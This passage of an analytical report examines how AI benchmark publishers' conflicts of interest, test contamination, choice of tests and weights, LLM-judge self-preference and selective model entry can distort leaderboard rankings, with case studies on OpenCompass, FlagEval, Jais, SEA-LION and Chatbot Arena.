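The gain is *f*(*q* − *p*), so it is smaller for models that already do well. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would gain only half a point from the same leak, while one at 20% would gain 7.5 points. Leaks therefore inflate scores most on very hard tests, where even the best models score badly.

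The formula assumes that the leaked questions are of average difficulty and that seeing them does not help the model with the others. If seeing them does help, the formula understates the leak's effect.

### The Aquila2 leak

BAAI has had a well-documented leak, involving another organisation's test. In 2023 it released Aquila2-34B, a language model with 34 billion parameters, and reported its results on several benchmarks, including GSM8K, OpenAI's set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems. BAAI then added a notice to the pages for the model and its chat version, saying that it had found the GSM8K test questions in the pre-training data and had withdrawn the score.

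BAAI traced the leak to a mathematical dataset of more than two million samples, which a regular partner had recommended. It contained all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, which made up less than 0.07% of the samples. Routine checks for duplicates and quality missed them because nobody had searched specifically for test questions. The *Aquila2 Technical Report* (2024) lists collaborators as well as the internet as sources of BAAI's training data.

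BAAI also searched the rest of the training data, about two trillion tokens (fragments of words), for other tests. In the first version of the notice, it reported that it had so far found no questions from MMLU or CMMLU, a similar test in Chinese. BAAI later replaced that sentence with a list of 21 test sets it had searched for, without giving the results. Presumably it found nothing, since the notice still withdrew only the GSM8K score, but it would have been better to say so.

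An outside measurement supports BAAI's account. *Skywork* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the technical report on a rival model from the Chinese company Kunlun, compared fourteen models by their *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text. The report measured each model's loss on the GSM8K test questions with their solutions and on imitations written by GPT-4. A model that has seen neither set should predict both about equally well.

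For thirteen of the models, the loss on the real test was between 0.11 lower and 0.05 higher than on the imitations. For Aquila2-34B it was 0.51 lower (0.78 against 1.29), so the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 46% in the real questions and 28% in the imitations. Wei and colleagues called the result an anomaly that deserved further study and did not accuse anyone. The table also included two of the Shanghai laboratory's InternLM models, with differences of −0.06 and +0.01, so there was no sign that either had been trained on the test.

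The leak affected a score that BAAI had published for its own model. BAAI says it was an accident, and the other evidence doesn't contradict this. The leak shows that an institute with its own testing platform could miss an exact copy of one of the field's best-known tests. It is not evidence that FlagEval favoured Aquila, because the test was OpenAI's and BAAI disclosed the mistake itself.

A laboratory's own benchmark can also end up in its training data by mistake. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set appeared word for word in the training data of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. Researchers at the institute had helped create ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, and the Olmo team reported the model's score on it. The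 team has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find the overlap only because the institute publishes its training data, which few developers do.

### What experiments show

A single copy of a test in the training data may barely raise a model's score. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models from scratch on web text mixed with zero to 3,162 copies of the test questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. Models trained with up to ten copies scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum.

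These models had not learned any mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the gains vanished. Training for longer on fresh text also reduced the gains. But the largest model had 344 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Aquila2-34B. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so the threshold of about 100 copies may be much lower for the models that appear on leaderboards.

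Contamination late in training takes much less data than contamination earlier on. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added questions from six mathematics and science tests to a model's fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning is the shorter stage of training that follows pre-training. The model's average score rose by 8.8 points more than with clean data alone.

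Training on questions that resemble those in a test can be just as valuable as training on the test questions themselves, and developers have less reason to feel guilty about it. Zhai told Wen that basically all large companies train on data similar to the test sets, and that this is almost the industry default. He gave no figures, but Wei and colleagues showed why it would be tempting. They briefly trained an early, weak version of Skywork on exercises and solutions like those in popular tests. Its GSM8K score rose from 6.9 to 40.7, while its predictions of ordinary web text got worse.

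Some of that gain could be real skill, since practising arithmetic can improve arithmetic skill. Spiesberger and colleagues tried to separate skill from familiarity with one test by training Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, and testing it on both halves. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on each half but barely changed on TrueDetective, a related set of mysteries. The model seemed to have learned how to do MuSR rather than how to reason about mysteries in general. However, TrueDetective is a weak comparison because Olmo 3 scored little better than chance on it before the training.

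Adding look-alike questions at a more realistic rate still had a large effect. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about four in every 10,000 training items are close equivalents of a test question. When they mixed in synthetic look-alikes at that rate, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR questions. The effect varied between benchmarks, so ten points should not be subtracted from every published score. But in the example with 500 questions, a ten-point gain would equal about 4.6 standard errors, even though none of the test questions had leaked.

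This makes a large private bank riskier than it appears. Suppose a laboratory draws 500 questions from its bank of 100,000 for the next edition of a ranking and lets its model train on some of the rest. It could truthfully say that the model had never seen the test. But if the same people wrote both sets in the same style, the model could still gain, as Olmo 3 did on the unseen half of MuSR. There is no evidence that the Shanghai laboratory has done this. A rule that protected only the questions in the current edition would allow such training, so a useful rule must cover the whole bank.

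### What detection methods miss

Developers usually search the training data for test questions and delete any matches. Most filters look for long runs of identical text, so they miss reworded questions. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the filters several developers had described, including those for GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, and ran them on look-alikes they had already found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed about 11% of the look-alikes for one programming benchmark and 0.6% for another.

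Outsiders usually cannot search the training data, so they examine the finished model. For example, they can show it the beginning of a test question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the first 60% of each question in a well-known set of 500 mathematics problems. The Qwen model completed 54.6% of them exactly, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. The Qwen model completed none of the questions in OpenCompass's newer LiveMathBench.

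Several of the researchers work at the Shanghai laboratory, and one is also an author of *OpenCompass*. The study is a good example of what a dual-role laboratory can contribute, because the researchers had a recent test available and used it to expose a problem that affected many other researchers' results. But the study examined only Qwen and Llama models, so it provides no information about Intern.

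The completion check works when a model has memorised a question in its original form. It failed on Aquila2-34B, which had seen the GSM8K test. Xu and colleagues found that the model kept writing "The answer is" where the benchmark introduces the answer with a row of symbols. Somebody had probably reformatted the questions before training, which was enough to prevent an exact match. The comparison of losses in *Skywork* was less sensitive to such changes because it measured how predictable the whole text was.

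Newer models are harder to check for contamination. Wang and colleagues tried ten detection methods on reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Some methods could identify contamination at first but became less reliable after the models had gone through further ordinary training. When the contamination came at the end of training, most did little better than guessing. One reason is that contaminated models also became more confident on similar questions they had not seen, so seen and unseen questions no longer looked different. A negative result from these methods is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

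All these checks also require the test questions. Kunlun's researchers could examine Aquila2 because anyone can download GSM8K, but an outsider who suspected that an Intern model had seen the private OpenCompass bank would have no questions to test it with. Epoch AI could look for an advantage by withholding some FrontierMath solutions from OpenAI, but a laboratory that writes its own benchmark can withhold questions only from some of its staff.

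The planned quarterly releases could help outsiders check whether a model was trained on the test questions. The Shanghai laboratory lets people download many of its Intern models, and a downloaded copy does not change. Once OpenCompass publishes a batch of 500 questions, anyone could test whether an Intern model from before the release predicts those questions better than newly written imitations, as Wei and colleagues did with GSM8K. This could reveal training on the exact questions, unless later training had hidden it. It would probably miss training on similar questions, and it could not detect a colleague's suggestion to add more botany to the training data.

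## Choosing what is measured and how answers are marked

A laboratory that keeps its private test questions from its training teams can still strongly influence which model comes first. It decides which abilities the ranking covers, how much each one counts, how to word the questions, and who or what marks the answers. Most of these choices have several defensible options.

### Which tests count, and for how much

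The academic leaderboard in *OpenCompass* gives its six benchmarks equal weight, which puts GLM-5 second with 78.98 and OpenAI's GPT-5 third with 78.84. One of the six is LiveCodeBench, a set of programming competition problems. Without it, GPT-5 would average 77.96 and GLM-5 77.54, and GLM-5 would drop to fifth because Kimi-K2.5 and a DeepSeek model would also pass it.

Either version is reasonable. Many people use these models to write code, but someone who wants help writing letters has little reason to care about programming competitions.

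The publisher would not even have to drop the test. GLM-5 leads GPT-5 by 2.95 points on LiveCodeBench and trails by 0.42 on the average of the other five. If LiveCodeBench has weight *w* and the others share the rest equally, then:

GLM-5's lead = 2.95*w* − 0.42(1 − *w*)

The lead disappears when *w* is about 12%. Equal weighting gives LiveCodeBench 16.7%, so a fairly small cut would put GPT-5 ahead.

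Equal weights also do not give the tests equal influence, because a test on which all the leading models do about equally well hardly affects their order. Among the top ten models, scores differ by up to 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam and up to 15 on LiveCodeBench, but by only 5 on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

Neither GLM-5 nor GPT-5 belongs to the Shanghai laboratory, and no Intern model appears in the table, so the example shows only how much the choice of tests can affect a ranking. OpenCompass supports 100 or more datasets, and there are more than a billion ways to choose six of them. Someone who had already seen the scores could probably find a reasonable-looking set that ranked a model near the top first. Choosing the tests before scoring the models would reduce this risk, but less so if the laboratory had tracked its own model on many benchmarks during training and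 knew where it did well.

It is also often unclear what a benchmark measures. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that more than half used a contested definition of the ability they were testing, or gave none. A publisher could fill a "reasoning" test with mathematical puzzles or legal arguments, and will probably choose whichever its staff think matters more.

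*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies for the European Commission's research service and concluded that no benchmark is neutral. That applies to benchmarks from universities as much as to those from the Shanghai laboratory. But when a laboratory both trains models and publishes benchmarks, the view of what matters that shaped its benchmark may also have guided the training of one of the models being tested.

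### Marking by rule, by judge, or by both

A marking rule, such as a program that looks for a capital letter, costs little to run and is repeatable, but it can reject correct answers because of their format. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Singapore's benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, which tells models to put a particular word before each answer, such as *Jawaban* ("answer") in Indonesian. A correct answer without that word gets no credit.

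The rule applies to every model and makes long replies easy to mark automatically, but it still helps a developer who has trained a model to produce the expected format. Rivals can do the same because the instructions are public, but they could not if the format were private.

OpenCompass has a two-step mode, in which a judge model sees only the answers that a rule has rejected, and a parallel mode, in which the rule and the judge both mark every answer. The parallel mode takes more computation. In both modes, an answer counts as correct if either the rule or the judge accepts it.

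This gives credit for correct answers with unusual phrasing, but nothing corrects the judge when it accepts wrong answers. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right, and the rule recognises 650 of those. The judge then marks the remaining 350 answers from each model, of which 50 are right and 300 are wrong. It accepts all the right ones, but also 2% of the first model's wrong answers and 5% of the second's, because the second model writes more persuasively. The final scores are 70.6% and 71.5%. Both models got the same number of questions right, but their scores differ by 0.9 percentage points, more than six times the gap between GLM-5 and GPT-5.

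OpenCompass reports the rule's accuracy, the judge's accuracy and the combined figure separately, so anyone with the full output can see how much the judge added. This check isn't possible for open-ended tasks, because the judge alone determines the score.

### How the Shanghai laboratory trains its judges

*CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the laboratory makes its own judge models. The team started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and collected public examples in which the better of two replies was known. A larger Qwen model wrote reasoned verdicts on these examples, and the team kept only the verdicts that picked the reply known to be better. They added answers to tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, which the same Qwen model marked and the team checked against the answer key. They also added pairs of replies in contrasting styles, from which the Qwen model chose according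 to a stated preference.

The trained judge compares two replies by describing what the user wanted, listing each reply's strengths and weaknesses, and reasoning from these to pick the better one. Its training rewarded verdicts that matched the label.

The wording of the judge's instructions can also change the result. When Zhang and colleagues added a few lines about users preferring more detailed replies, the score of a rival judge, RISE, fell by 10.67% on a difficult set of chat comparisons. CompassJudger-2 was less sensitive to the change.

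The laboratory also built JudgerBenchV2, a benchmark for models that judge other models' replies. It has 100 real user questions in each of ten areas, and pairs replies from ten models with replies from GPT-4o-mini. The answer key is the majority vote of two DeepSeek models and one Qwen model on which reply is better, with no human marking, so a judge model scores well by agreeing with that majority. One of those three models, DeepSeek-V3, was also tested and got the highest score, 64.43.

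On JudgerBenchV2, the larger version of CompassJudger-2 scored 62.21, slightly below the 62.97 of the Qwen model it started from. If the benchmark was designed to favour the laboratory's own judge, it did not put that judge ahead of the Qwen model. The larger CompassJudger-2 did have the best average across four judge benchmarks, three of them from other groups.

Zhang and colleagues do not report testing whether CompassJudger-2 favours answers from Intern models. The judge may have inherited Qwen's preferences, which could help Alibaba's models more than the laboratory's.

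### Whether judges favour their own answers

The largest recent experiment on this, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), used 620 medical questions that practising American doctors had submitted to an online service. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question. The same eight then judged the answers. Each saw all eight answers to a question in random order and without names, scored them on criteria such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst.

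A judge that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own author

On average, the eight judges placed their own answers 1.22 places closer to first than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight favoured their own. The effect was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers about 1.7th on average, while the other judges ranked them about 4.7th. The two Qwen models wrote the weakest answers overall, but they also ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did.

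When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 of the questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so the names do not explain it. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. A likelier explanation is that a model writes the sort of answer it has learned to treat as good and then marks by the same standard, as human examiners probably do too. Hiding the names, the usual precaution, therefore leaves most of the self-preference in place.

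When a laboratory both trains models and publishes benchmarks, whether AI judges favour related models matters as much as whether they favour themselves. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked the two answers from their own company's models 1.27 places higher than other companies' judges did. But that figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't show how much a judge favours another model from the same company. Bansal and Maini's simulation of data vendors offers a more direct hint, because GPT-4o and Claude disagreed about two models, one trained on GPT-4o's answers and the other on Claude's.

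The main weakness of Ansari and colleagues' study is that doctors had not finished their review, so the study cannot show whether the author or the seven other judges came closer to an expert's opinion. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses the same problem by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold judgments", which stand in for the answers' real quality.

The size of the effect also varies widely. In 200 simulated doctor-patient consultations, Ansari and colleagues measured a self-preference of only 0.53 to 0.62 places, depending on the length of the conversation. *UDA* (2025) reports a range from −38% to +90% on Arena Hard, a set of open-ended requests, so some judges underrated their own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports the effect in judges of images too, which is relevant to publishers such as BAAI that build image and video models.

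A publisher can easily reduce the effect by using several unrelated judges. With eight equally weighted judges, an average self-preference of 1.22 places moves a model's overall rank by only about 0.15 places. A publisher that prefers to use its own judge can at least measure the bias. Anyone can download CompassJudger and many of the Intern models, so outsiders could also check whether CompassJudger ranks Intern answers higher than other judges do.

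### Training a model with the examiner's judge

In the OpenCompass team's plan for integrating training and evaluation, which Zhai explained to Wen, groups of likely users first try a model, such as scientists for a research tool or pupils for a teaching tool. The team assesses the quality of the model's information, how well it solves the users' problem, and how smoothly they can work with it.

According to Wen, the team has used such feedback to train a judge that closely matches human preferences. The judge can then act as a *reward model*, whose scores steer another model's training. Typically, the model in training writes several replies to a request, the judge scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

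The benefit of a judge model is that it can score thousands of long replies in an hour, while a person takes minutes to assess one, so developers can correct a weakness as soon as an evaluation reveals it. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that a judge model's criticism is useful. They had three models revise their answers after reading criticism from the smaller version of CompassJudger-2. Across three tests of open-ended answers, a Llama model's average rose from 35.35 to 38.48, a Qwen model's from 50.34 to 52.30, and that of the laboratory's own InternLM3 from 58.57 to 59.54. Criticism from RISE made two of the three models worse.

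The experiment changed the answers without retraining the models, so it shows only that the criticism might help in training. InternLM3, the laboratory's own model, gained the least, so the result does not suggest that the judge was especially useful to it.

A judge's score combines the real quality of a reply with the judge's errors, and training rewards both. Suppose a model writes eight replies to each request. Their real quality varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the judge's errors vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge's scores then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24. If everything follows a normal distribution, the highest-scoring of the eight replies will on average score about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, or 3.2 points. About 2.5 points of that, or four-fifths, comes from better quality, and the other 0.6 comes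 from errors in the reply's favour.

A model that learned to write such replies every time would seem to improve by 3.2 points if the same judge marked it again. Human readers, or a judge with unrelated errors, would see an improvement of about 2.5 points. In a public ranking, the laboratory's model would gain the extra 0.6 points, but rivals trained with other judges would not.

Real judges' errors are less random than this, which makes them easier for a model to learn. In a medical experiment, Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, even after they adjusted for which model wrote it. Some of the extra length was probably useful. But a model trained to score well with such judges would learn to write longer answers whether or not readers wanted them.

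Wen does not report that the laboratory has trained an Intern model with this judge or used the judge to mark a public leaderboard. The ranking would be flawed only if the laboratory did both, or if it used one judge for training and another with similar errors for the leaderboard. That flaw would matter to a hospital choosing between two finished models, because the hospital needs a test that has not influenced either model's training.

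### Tests in Arabic and Southeast Asian languages

Favouritism is hardest to tell from a real advantage when the test is in a language that most developers neglect. A public body that wants better AI in Arabic or Burmese has good reason to train a model in that language and to write a test in it. Its model should then do well on the test even without favouritism, because both projects had the same goal.

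MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, is a state-backed institution that both trains models and publishes benchmarks. *ArabicMMLU* (Koto, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how ten native Arabic speakers collected 14,575 multiple-choice questions, mostly from school exams, from public sources in eight countries. Neha Sengupta of the technology company Core42, one of the paper's co-authors, was also lead author of the paper on the first Jais model. Jais scored higher on the benchmark than every other open model tested, but about ten points lower than GPT-4.

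The SEA-LION models have a similar record on AI Singapore's SEA-HELM benchmark:

| Test | Publisher's model | Best open rival in its group | Best model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU, 2024 | Jais-chat 30B: 62.3 | AceGPT-chat 13B: 52.6 | GPT-4: 72.5 |
| SEA-HELM, 2025, chat models with 7–9 billion parameters | SEA-LION v3 9B: 63.2 | Gemma 2 9B: 60.0 | GPT-4o: 68.9 |
| SEA-HELM, 2025, chat models with 20–72 billion parameters | SEA-LION v3 70B: 67.1 | Gemma 2 27B: 65.4 | GPT-4o: 68.9 |

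The publisher's model scores highest in its group each time but below a large commercial model. Favouritism could produce this pattern, but so could extra training in the languages tested. Scores on other people's tests are more informative. *Jais 2* (2026) reports that a later Jais model had the highest accuracy on ArabicMMLU, but also on AlGhafa and AraTrust, which other researchers wrote. It did not come first on a human translation of MMLU that MBZUAI supplied. The model therefore seems to be good at Arabic, not just at its maker's tests.

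MBZUAI has since changed the tests as well as the model. *Jais 3* (Jais Team, 2026) reports that many popular Arabic benchmarks contain mistakes. The answer key for one ArabicMMLU question, for example, gives NATO 15 members instead of 32. The team had three AI judges inspect 15 sets of questions and deleted the questions that all three considered faulty, 5.3% of the total. The usual scoring method compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed options. The team replaced this with written answers marked by an AI judge, and added several new tests of its own. The same report introduces the Jais 3 models and says that they match or beat the best open models of every size on Arabic.

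Most of these changes are easy to defend, since a test should not penalise a model for correctly stating how many countries are in NATO, and reasoning models often produce an explanation before their answer. But the same team chose the questions, the marking method and the training data, and its own model was one of those being compared. The team published the deleted questions and the evaluation code, so a sceptic can restore the questions and see whether the ranking changes.

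SEA-HELM is an even closer case of a defensible choice that helps its publisher's model. Susanto and colleagues average the scores within each language, then weight the five languages equally. Among large base models, which have not yet had chat training, SEA-LION v3 70B came first with 58.7, ahead of Qwen2.5-72B with 58.6. Without Tamil, Qwen would have led by 58.3 to 56.7. AI Singapore trained SEA-LION for Tamil, which Alibaba does not list among the languages Qwen supports.

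Tamil is an official language of Singapore, so a Singaporean public body would probably include it regardless of how its model scored. Without Tamil, SEA-LION would still have led chat models of the same size by about a point. The marking does not appear to favour SEA-LION either. GPT-4 judges the conversation test, and Sailor2, a smaller regional rival, did exceptionally well on it. *SEA-LION* (2025) reports that the 9-billion-parameter SEA-LION v3 also had the highest average in a comparison on English, mathematics and reasoning, so its strength extended beyond the regional benchmark.

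The latest results are harder to interpret. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) uses a version of SEA-HELM that adds Burmese and Malay, and averages eight runs per model to reduce the effect of luck. The larger new model scores 63.44, compared with 49.30 for the NVIDIA model it is built on. Tamil and Burmese account for about three-fifths of the improvement. Without Burmese, the new model would still lead, but by 12.1 points instead of 14.1.

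The smaller model did worse than one of its NVIDIA predecessors on the Thai and Vietnamese culture tests, by about 17 and 12 points, which would be surprising if the test were rigged in its favour. But AI Singapore's report compares SEA-LION v4.8 only with NVIDIA's models, so it shows that the extra training worked on AI Singapore's own test but not how the model compares with other developers' models. If the gain in Burmese is real, the model should also beat its NVIDIA predecessor on a Burmese test that AI Singapore did not write.

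## Which models are ranked, left out or made by partners

The publisher of a ranking decides which models to include, which version of each to test, and which results to report. These choices can change what the ranking seems to show even if the questions and marking are fair.

A laboratory that trains models has to decide whether to rank its own. It may also have to rank the models of *affiliated developers*, meaning companies or institutes tied to it by shared staff, ownership or joint work on models.

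### Intern models in the OpenCompass rankings

None of the 52 language models in the *OpenCompass* table is an Intern model. The paper describes the selection as "most mainstream models" and does not explain why Intern models are absent.

The table lists ten models from Alibaba, two of them with only 4 billion parameters, so the Intern models are not too obscure to include. There is also no technical obstacle to including them, since OpenCompass provides a tutorial for testing Intern-S1 with its toolkit.

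There is also little sign that the laboratory was hiding a weak model. Codesota (2026), a website that collects benchmark results, lists two scores from the Intern-S1-Pro paper on tests that the leaderboard also uses: 93.1 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 86.6 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These scores would have put the model ninth on AIME 2025 and second on MMLU-Pro. The laboratory may have used different settings in its paper, and the leaderboard has four other tests, so these scores do not show where the model would have ranked overall.

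Other developers' models are missing too. The table has none from xAI or Mistral, and Anthropic's only entry is Claude Sonnet 4, in 35th place. The selection may simply be a bit haphazard.

The laboratory has no publicly known rule against ranking its own models, and its practice has varied. OpenCompass added support for InternLM2 in January 2024 and told users that the model had performed extremely well. Two weeks later, the laboratory released the results of OpenCompass 2.0. *China-Developed Large AI Models Are Still Weak in Complex Reasoning* (Liu, 2024) reported that GPT-4 Turbo scored 61.8 out of 100, with models from Zhipu, Alibaba and Baidu just below. It mentions no Intern model. The laboratory said that it had not covered every large developer and would test more models next time.

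OpenCompass includes its own laboratory's Intern models in its ranking of multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Its post on the August 2025 edition, *Seed持续领跑,国产开源模型异军突起丨多模态模型8月最新榜单揭晓*, counts InternVL3.5-241B-A28B among the leading models, but says that these still have weaknesses in judging image quality. It also reports that InternVL3-38B, like GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Opus, refused to answer some questions about who was in a picture. ByteDance's Seed model came first in general perception.

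The laboratory may have left its own models out of the text table to avoid a conflict of interest. Leaving them out prevents them from benefiting from a lenient marking rule or a choice of tests that favours them.

But a judge who steps aside normally announces it, every time. If a laboratory ranks its models in one table and omits them from another without explanation, readers cannot tell whether it is avoiding a conflict of interest or entering only the models it expects to do well. The Intern-S1-Pro scores make selective entry less likely for the 2026 table, though they cover only two of the six tests.

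Because the leaderboard leaves out Intern-S1-Pro, someone choosing between it and GLM-5 has to compare a score from the laboratory's own paper with one from the leaderboard, and small differences in the settings could decide which model scores higher. Readers also cannot check whether the leaderboard would have favoured the laboratory's model.

### BAAI's models and FlagEval

BAAI's own models are missing from the main results in two FlagEval papers. *FlagEvalMM* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the toolkit behind BAAI's rankings of models that interpret or generate images and video. The team had tested more than 50 models that interpret them and 30 that generate them. The paper shows results for "some frontier models": twelve that answer questions about images and nine that generate images. It cites BAAI's Emu3 as an example of a model meant to do both, but gives no score for it.

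The Shanghai laboratory's InternVL2.5-78B had an average rank of 6.9 across the tests, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and better than GPT-4o, at 8.1. Only Gemini 2.0 Pro and two Qwen models did better. These results give no sign that BAAI wanted the other big state-backed laboratory to do badly.

The voting platform FlagEval-Arena had four rankings in March 2025, for chat, questions about images, image generation and video generation. Zheng and colleagues list six models for image generation and the top ten for each of the other three, and none of these 36 entries is from BAAI. They say they mainly included systems from Chinese companies, which they accessed through the companies' official services. This might explain the absence of BAAI, which gives its models away, although Zheng and colleagues also included some well-known open models.

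Zheng and colleagues also left out some very recent or unreliable systems because their scores were too uncertain, and shortened the lists to save space. These are good reasons, but readers can't tell whether a BAAI model is missing because the team never entered it, dropped it for lack of reliable data, or tested it and ranked it eleventh or lower.

Both papers disclose a grant from China's National Science and Technology Major Project. Neither discusses the possible conflict of interest when an institute ranks models and also trains its own. Zheng and colleagues say they strictly limit the number of systems from any one organisation, which is a useful safeguard if they also apply the limit to their employer.

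| Ranking | Models shown | Publisher's own models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass, text, 2026 paper | 52 | None |
| OpenCompass, multimodal, August 2025 | Full list not in the post | InternVL3.5-241B-A28B and InternVL3-38B |
| FlagEval, questions about images, 2025 paper | 12, from more than 50 tested | None |
| FlagEval, image generation, 2025 paper | 9, from a larger set | None |
| FlagEval-Arena, March 2025 | 36 entries in four partial lists | None |

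### SenseTime and other affiliated developers

A laboratory can leave out its own models and still have a conflict of interest if it ranks those of a close partner. The clearest example is SenseTime, a Hong Kong-listed AI company that has worked with the Shanghai laboratory since the first Intern language model. Language Log's *InternLM* reproduces the June 2023 announcement, which says the two developed that model "with equal contribution", in collaboration with three universities. They also collaborated on the second generation.

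They have also shared a senior scientist, Lin Dahua. When the laboratory released the OpenCompass 2.0 results in January 2024, Lin, speaking as one of its scientists, told Liu that many Chinese chatbots were good enough for customer service but could not yet be trusted with serious work such as analysing a company's accounts.

Lin is also a co-founder of SenseTime. The company quoted him as its co-founder, executive director and chief scientist in a press release about its SenseNova-V6.5 Pro coming first in OpenCompass's multimodal academic ranking. The model scored 82.2 points, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The undated release must be from August 2025 or later, because GPT-5 came out that month. It does not mention Lin's work at the laboratory or the jointly developed models, and it describes OpenCompass as fair, open and reproducible.

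In an earlier press release, SenseTime reported that SenseNova-V6 Pro had come first in the same ranking with 80.4, and that another of its models had led the ranking at the start of 2025.

These facts show a close tie between the laboratory and a company that has repeatedly topped one of its rankings, but they are not evidence of manipulation. SenseTime has specialised in computer vision for years, so one would expect it to do well on this kind of test. The ranking also uses public sets of questions, which leave less room for favouritism than private ones would. It is also unclear whether Lin still worked at the laboratory when SenseNova-V6.5 Pro came first, or whether he ever had a say in how OpenCompass scored models. But a buyer who read only the press release would think that the ranking came from an organisation with no ties to SenseTime.

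Tsinghua University in Beijing and the AI company Zhipu are a similar pair, but their connection to the ranking is less well documented. In January 2024 the University of Hong Kong's *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测*, an evaluation of Chinese-language models, credited ChatGLM3 to "Tsinghua & Zhipu". The Zhongguancun Laboratory and a research centre at Tsinghua jointly publish SuperBench, a set of tests for language models.

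The March 2024 edition of SuperBench compared 14 models. Huanqiu (2024), in *清华大模型报告:文心一言4.0整体表现亮眼*, reported that Baidu's ERNIE Bot 4.0 beat Zhipu's GLM-4 by 0.41 points in Chinese comprehension. ERNIE Bot 4.0 also beat GLM-4 in reading comprehension and had the highest safety score of any model. The article is about Baidu's success and may have left out tests that GLM-4 won, so it cannot establish that SuperBench treated Zhipu neutrally. It does show that Zhipu did not come first on every test, despite its tie to SuperBench.

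It is hard to say where affiliation ends. The Shanghai laboratory built Atria Dawn Preview on Zhipu's GLM and its CompassJudger judges on Alibaba models. Anyone may build on an openly available model, so this does not make Zhipu or Alibaba a partner. Still, it gives the laboratory a mild interest in the reputation of GLM, the basis of its new model.

### What selective entry did to Chatbot Arena

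The most detailed evidence on selective entry comes from Chatbot Arena, the American counterpart of FlagEval-Arena. Visitors to the site vote between two unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Eight of the thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site, as the paper discloses. They began the study after noticing that one of their models seemed to appear less often than its commercial rivals.

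"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under false names before choosing one to publish. Meta had 27 such versions on the main site shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's ranking for images. Google had ten on the main site, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

This can inflate a ranking because every rating contains some luck. If *N* versions have true ratings equal to *β*, and each measured rating *β̂* contains some random error, then:

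expected value of max(*β̂*₁, …, *β̂*ₙ) > *β*

To see how much chance affected the ratings, Singh and colleagues entered the same 8-billion-parameter model twice without telling the site's operators. The two copies were rated 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which were rated 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

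The 95% confidence intervals for the identical copies were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of almost 11. If a developer entered 27 equally good versions with independent errors of that size, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high. A 20-point lead on this scale means winning about 53% of votes. This advantage is small, but it could move a model up several places where ratings are close together.

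LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this, pointing out that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. This is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer who publishes only the highest of several ratings takes advantage of that noise.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it and got much bigger gains, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note by the Arena team, objects that the simulation drew ratings from a bell curve whose width Singh and colleagues had chosen, and that this width determined the result. In the team's own simulation, a developer who tested 50 identical versions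 with 3,000 votes each gained only about 11 points. That is roughly consistent with the estimate of 20 points, since more votes mean smaller errors. The team adds that the gain disappears as new visitors vote on the published model.

The Arena team has the stronger argument about luck. But most of a developer's versions differ, so choosing the best of them produces a lasting gain. LMArena sees this as a benefit because it believes a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that the version visitors like most may not be the best for other purposes.

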